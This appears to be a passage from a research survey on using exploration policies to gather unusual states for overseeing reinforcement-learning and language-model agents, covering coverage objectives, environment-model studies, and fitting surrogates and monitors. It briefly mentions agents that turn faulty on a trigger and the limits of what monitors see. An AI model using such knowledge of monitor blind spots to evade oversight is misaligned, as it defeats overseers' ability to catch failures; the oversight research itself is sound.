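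Exploration produced a statistically significant improvement over both other groups, but only to about chance level. With 100 independent answers, the standard error for guessing is about 5 percentage points, so 36.4% is indistinguishable from chance. The average could also combine people who understood the agent with others who were still misled.

Poor coverage probably doesn't explain the low score, because participants had likely seen relevant examples and still couldn't reliably recognise the agent's behaviour. If the rooms were equally likely, two or three of the ten explored recordings would begin in the test room on average, and there would be only a 6% chance that none did.

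The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. This task used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right. All the normal recordings began in the top-left room, so someone relying on them would expect the first agent always to succeed, which is wrong in three rooms, and the second always to fail, which is right in three rooms. These effects may have partly cancelled out. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, answering "fail" every time would have scored about 75%, more than any of the groups did.

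These are small samples of non-experts, and Frost and colleagues suggest repeating the study with developers who have time to get to know an agent. Such a study could also use harder environments, where the explorer would have to learn to reach new states.

### Why uniform coverage becomes infeasible

In the four-room world, an explorer can reach any state in a few dozen moves. The grid for half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, has $10^{17}$ states. Visiting each one once at a million states per second would take over 3,000 years.

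Sampling states at random from the whole space doesn't solve the problem, because almost none of them will be relevant. If the robot normally keeps each of its 17 variables within the middle half of its range, only one combination in $2^{17}$, or 131,072, lies in its normal region. A uniform sample of 100,000 states would contain fewer than one such state on average. The rest would have at least one variable outside its normal range, and many would be physically impossible.

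Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, add that a uniform distribution may not exist when variables have no upper limit, and that even when one exists, it may be impossible for any policy to achieve. The dry board has the second problem, because every run spends one of its seven steps (14%) in the starting cell, while an even spread over the 29 reachable cells would allow only 3.4%. The hard-coded explorer avoids this by spreading out only the handover points, not the states it passes through on the way.

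### What explorers can aim for instead

A common alternative is to spread visits as widely as the environment permits. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, define this as choosing the policy that maximises

$$H(d) = -\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log d(s,a),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. They compute the policy directly from the environment's transition rules, without repeated trial runs, but tested it only in grid worlds.

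Entropy is a poor guide to whether an explorer has missed something. An explorer that visits 100 state-action pairs equally often has an entropy of $\log 100 \approx 4.605$. One that never visits one of the pairs and visits the other 99 equally often has an entropy of 4.595, only 0.2% lower. But if the missed pair contains the failure, the ratio $C$ is infinite.

Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, describe a family of objectives that can penalise such omissions more heavily. The overseer gives each pair a weight $\mu(s,a)$ for its importance, and a setting $\rho$ controls how strongly the explorer favours neglected pairs. The pull towards a pair is $(\mu/d)^{\rho}$. If one pair has a ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 2, the pull towards the first is 5 times as strong at $\rho = 1$ and 125 times as strong at $\rho = 3$. As $\rho$ grows, the objective approaches

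$$\min_d \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}.$$

If $\mu$ is the target distribution, the objective to minimise is the ratio $C$ itself, calculated over state-action pairs. This objective best suits an overseer who wants a guarantee, but minimising it still can't make the ratio small in a very large space.

The choice of objective can affect how many states the agent reaches. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) compares a coverage objective based on a similar ratio with maximum entropy in MountainCar. The coverage method explored both hills and reached more states, even though the maximum-entropy method produced a distribution with higher entropy.

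For images and other complex states, Pratticò and colleagues minimise the average similarity between pairs of visited states. If every state counts as completely different from every other, the average is $\sum_x d(x)^2$, the chance that two random visits are to the same state. Otherwise, the result depends on a learned measure of similarity, and an explorer might treat a dangerous state as already covered because its representation resembles a familiar state's.

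The explorer can also stay near the agent's normal behaviour. Frost and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution over states within some radius of those seen in training, for overseers who expect deployment to be similar. Adamczyk and colleagues describe a related variant that penalises the explorer for departing from a reference policy, which could be the agent's own. Both options reduce the space to search but miss failures further away.

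*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) restricts exploration to the kinds of behaviour found in expert demonstrations. When states can be listed individually, this means covering only those the demonstrator visits with probability at least $\epsilon$. This suits a robot looking for the right cup, which should try different cups instead of waving its arm at random. But if the demonstrator is the agent under oversight, the restriction excludes the rare states the overseer wanted to add. Demonstrations from people or other agents might be more useful.

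Variety can also be uninformative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never, and a display of random digits and colours unrelated to the alarm. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off the display, or keep the display running. Several standard rewards for rare or surprising observations favour keeping it on. Similarly, an explorer rewarded for variety could fill an overseer's recordings with new scenery that has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

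### Evidence from learned models of environments

Two studies of *environment models*, which predict the next state from the current state and action, show how data collection affects accuracy in states outside the collected data. These models are not oversight tools because they do not predict what the agent will do, though *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends one to predict an agent's failures.

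For *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025) collected 100,000 samples for each model. Some came from sampling the state space evenly, and others from agents that acted at random, pursued the task's reward or maximised entropy. The table shows $R^2$, averaged over test data from all these sources. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

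| Source of fitting data | MountainCar | CartPole | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best even sampling method | 0.9995 | 0.981 | below −1 | below −1 |
| Random and task-trained agents | 0.987 | 0.397 | 0.411 | 0.434 |
| Those two plus the entropy agent | 0.999 | 0.850 | 0.549 | 0.573 |

Sampling states evenly worked best in MountainCar and CartPole, which have two and four state variables, but failed badly in half-cheetah and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Adding the entropy agent's data helped in all four environments, though part of this benefit may come from the tests, which included data from the same agent. Even the best mixture was far from perfect in the two larger environments.

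*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026) compares random data with data from an improving policy. The environment is a layer of fluid heated from below, where an agent controls 12 heaters to reduce the flow of heat. Without control, the fluid forms four rotating cells. Trained agents merge these into two, which carry less heat.

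The model fitted to random actions couldn't predict the two-cell states, because random heating almost never produces them. The model fitted alongside an improving policy could, but it was less accurate on the original four-cell states. Plotzki and Peitz suggest that it had overfitted to the policy's well-chosen actions. They based this comparison on example predictions, but they also measured the performance of agents trained entirely inside each model. They used the Nusselt number, a measure of heat transport for which lower is better.

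| Where the agent trained | Nusselt number |
|---|---|
| No control | 4.00 |
| Model fitted to random actions | 3.31 |
| Model fitted alongside the policy | 2.97 |
| Full simulation | 2.74 |

The random-action model achieved 55% of the improvement that full simulation did, and the policy-driven model achieved 82%. Each kind of data left out states that the other covered, which gives an overseer a reason to add explored states to the normal traces instead of replacing those traces. The results also show that random actions explore poorly when reaching a state requires a long, coordinated sequence of moves.

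### Using exploration to fit explanations and monitors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an exploration policy to fit or test an explanation or monitor. The closest is *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025), which trains new networks to copy an already trained agent. It collects the training data using Explore-Go, a method that *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) proposed for training agents. An exploration policy acts for up to 49 steps at the start of each run, then the original agent takes over, and only the agent's steps go into the training data.

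In a four-room world with 200 unseen layouts, copies fitted to this more varied data did significantly better than copies fitted to the agent's normal runs. A group of ten copies with averaged outputs also did significantly better than the original agent, which reached the goal in about 74% of those layouts.

A copy that succeeds more often than the original agent must act differently from it in some states, so it can explain the original less well even though it is a better controller, as with VIPER's trees. Weltevrede and colleagues measured reward but did not measure how closely the copy matches the original.

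They also tested a dataset in which half of the states came from the explorer's own runs. Copies that learned from the original agent's action probabilities in those states did well, but copies that learned from the recorded actions did much worse because they also imitated the explorer. An overseer who fits a surrogate to explored states should therefore label each state with the original agent's action, as DAgger does.

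Other recent work uses parts of this idea. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) rewards a search for novelty and finds more varied crashes, but it tests the agent, not a tool for overseeing it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets people request clips of particular situations, and tests this on driving agents that turn faulty when a trigger occurs. It relies on people to choose what to look for and has no explorer to produce new states. Saulières reviews 54 works on explaining single actions, only five of which show people altered states in which the agent would act differently.

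For language-model agents, *State2State* (2026) collects reachable states by choosing at random among the available actions. It does not use a language model to explore because the model may be biased towards states that resemble ordinary human tasks. It uses the collected states as training goals, but an overseer could use the same method to gather states for a monitor.

Returning control to the agent is harder with a language model than on a board. A board agent placed at (4, 1) sees only its location, so it doesn't matter who moved it there. A language model receives the whole transcript, including any turns the explorer wrote, and may treat those turns as foreign, as it may with prefilled text. An overseer could instead let the explorer change the files or the inbox, then start the agent in a new session without the explorer's turns. That would cover unusual environments, but not situations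 that depend on what the agent has already said or done.
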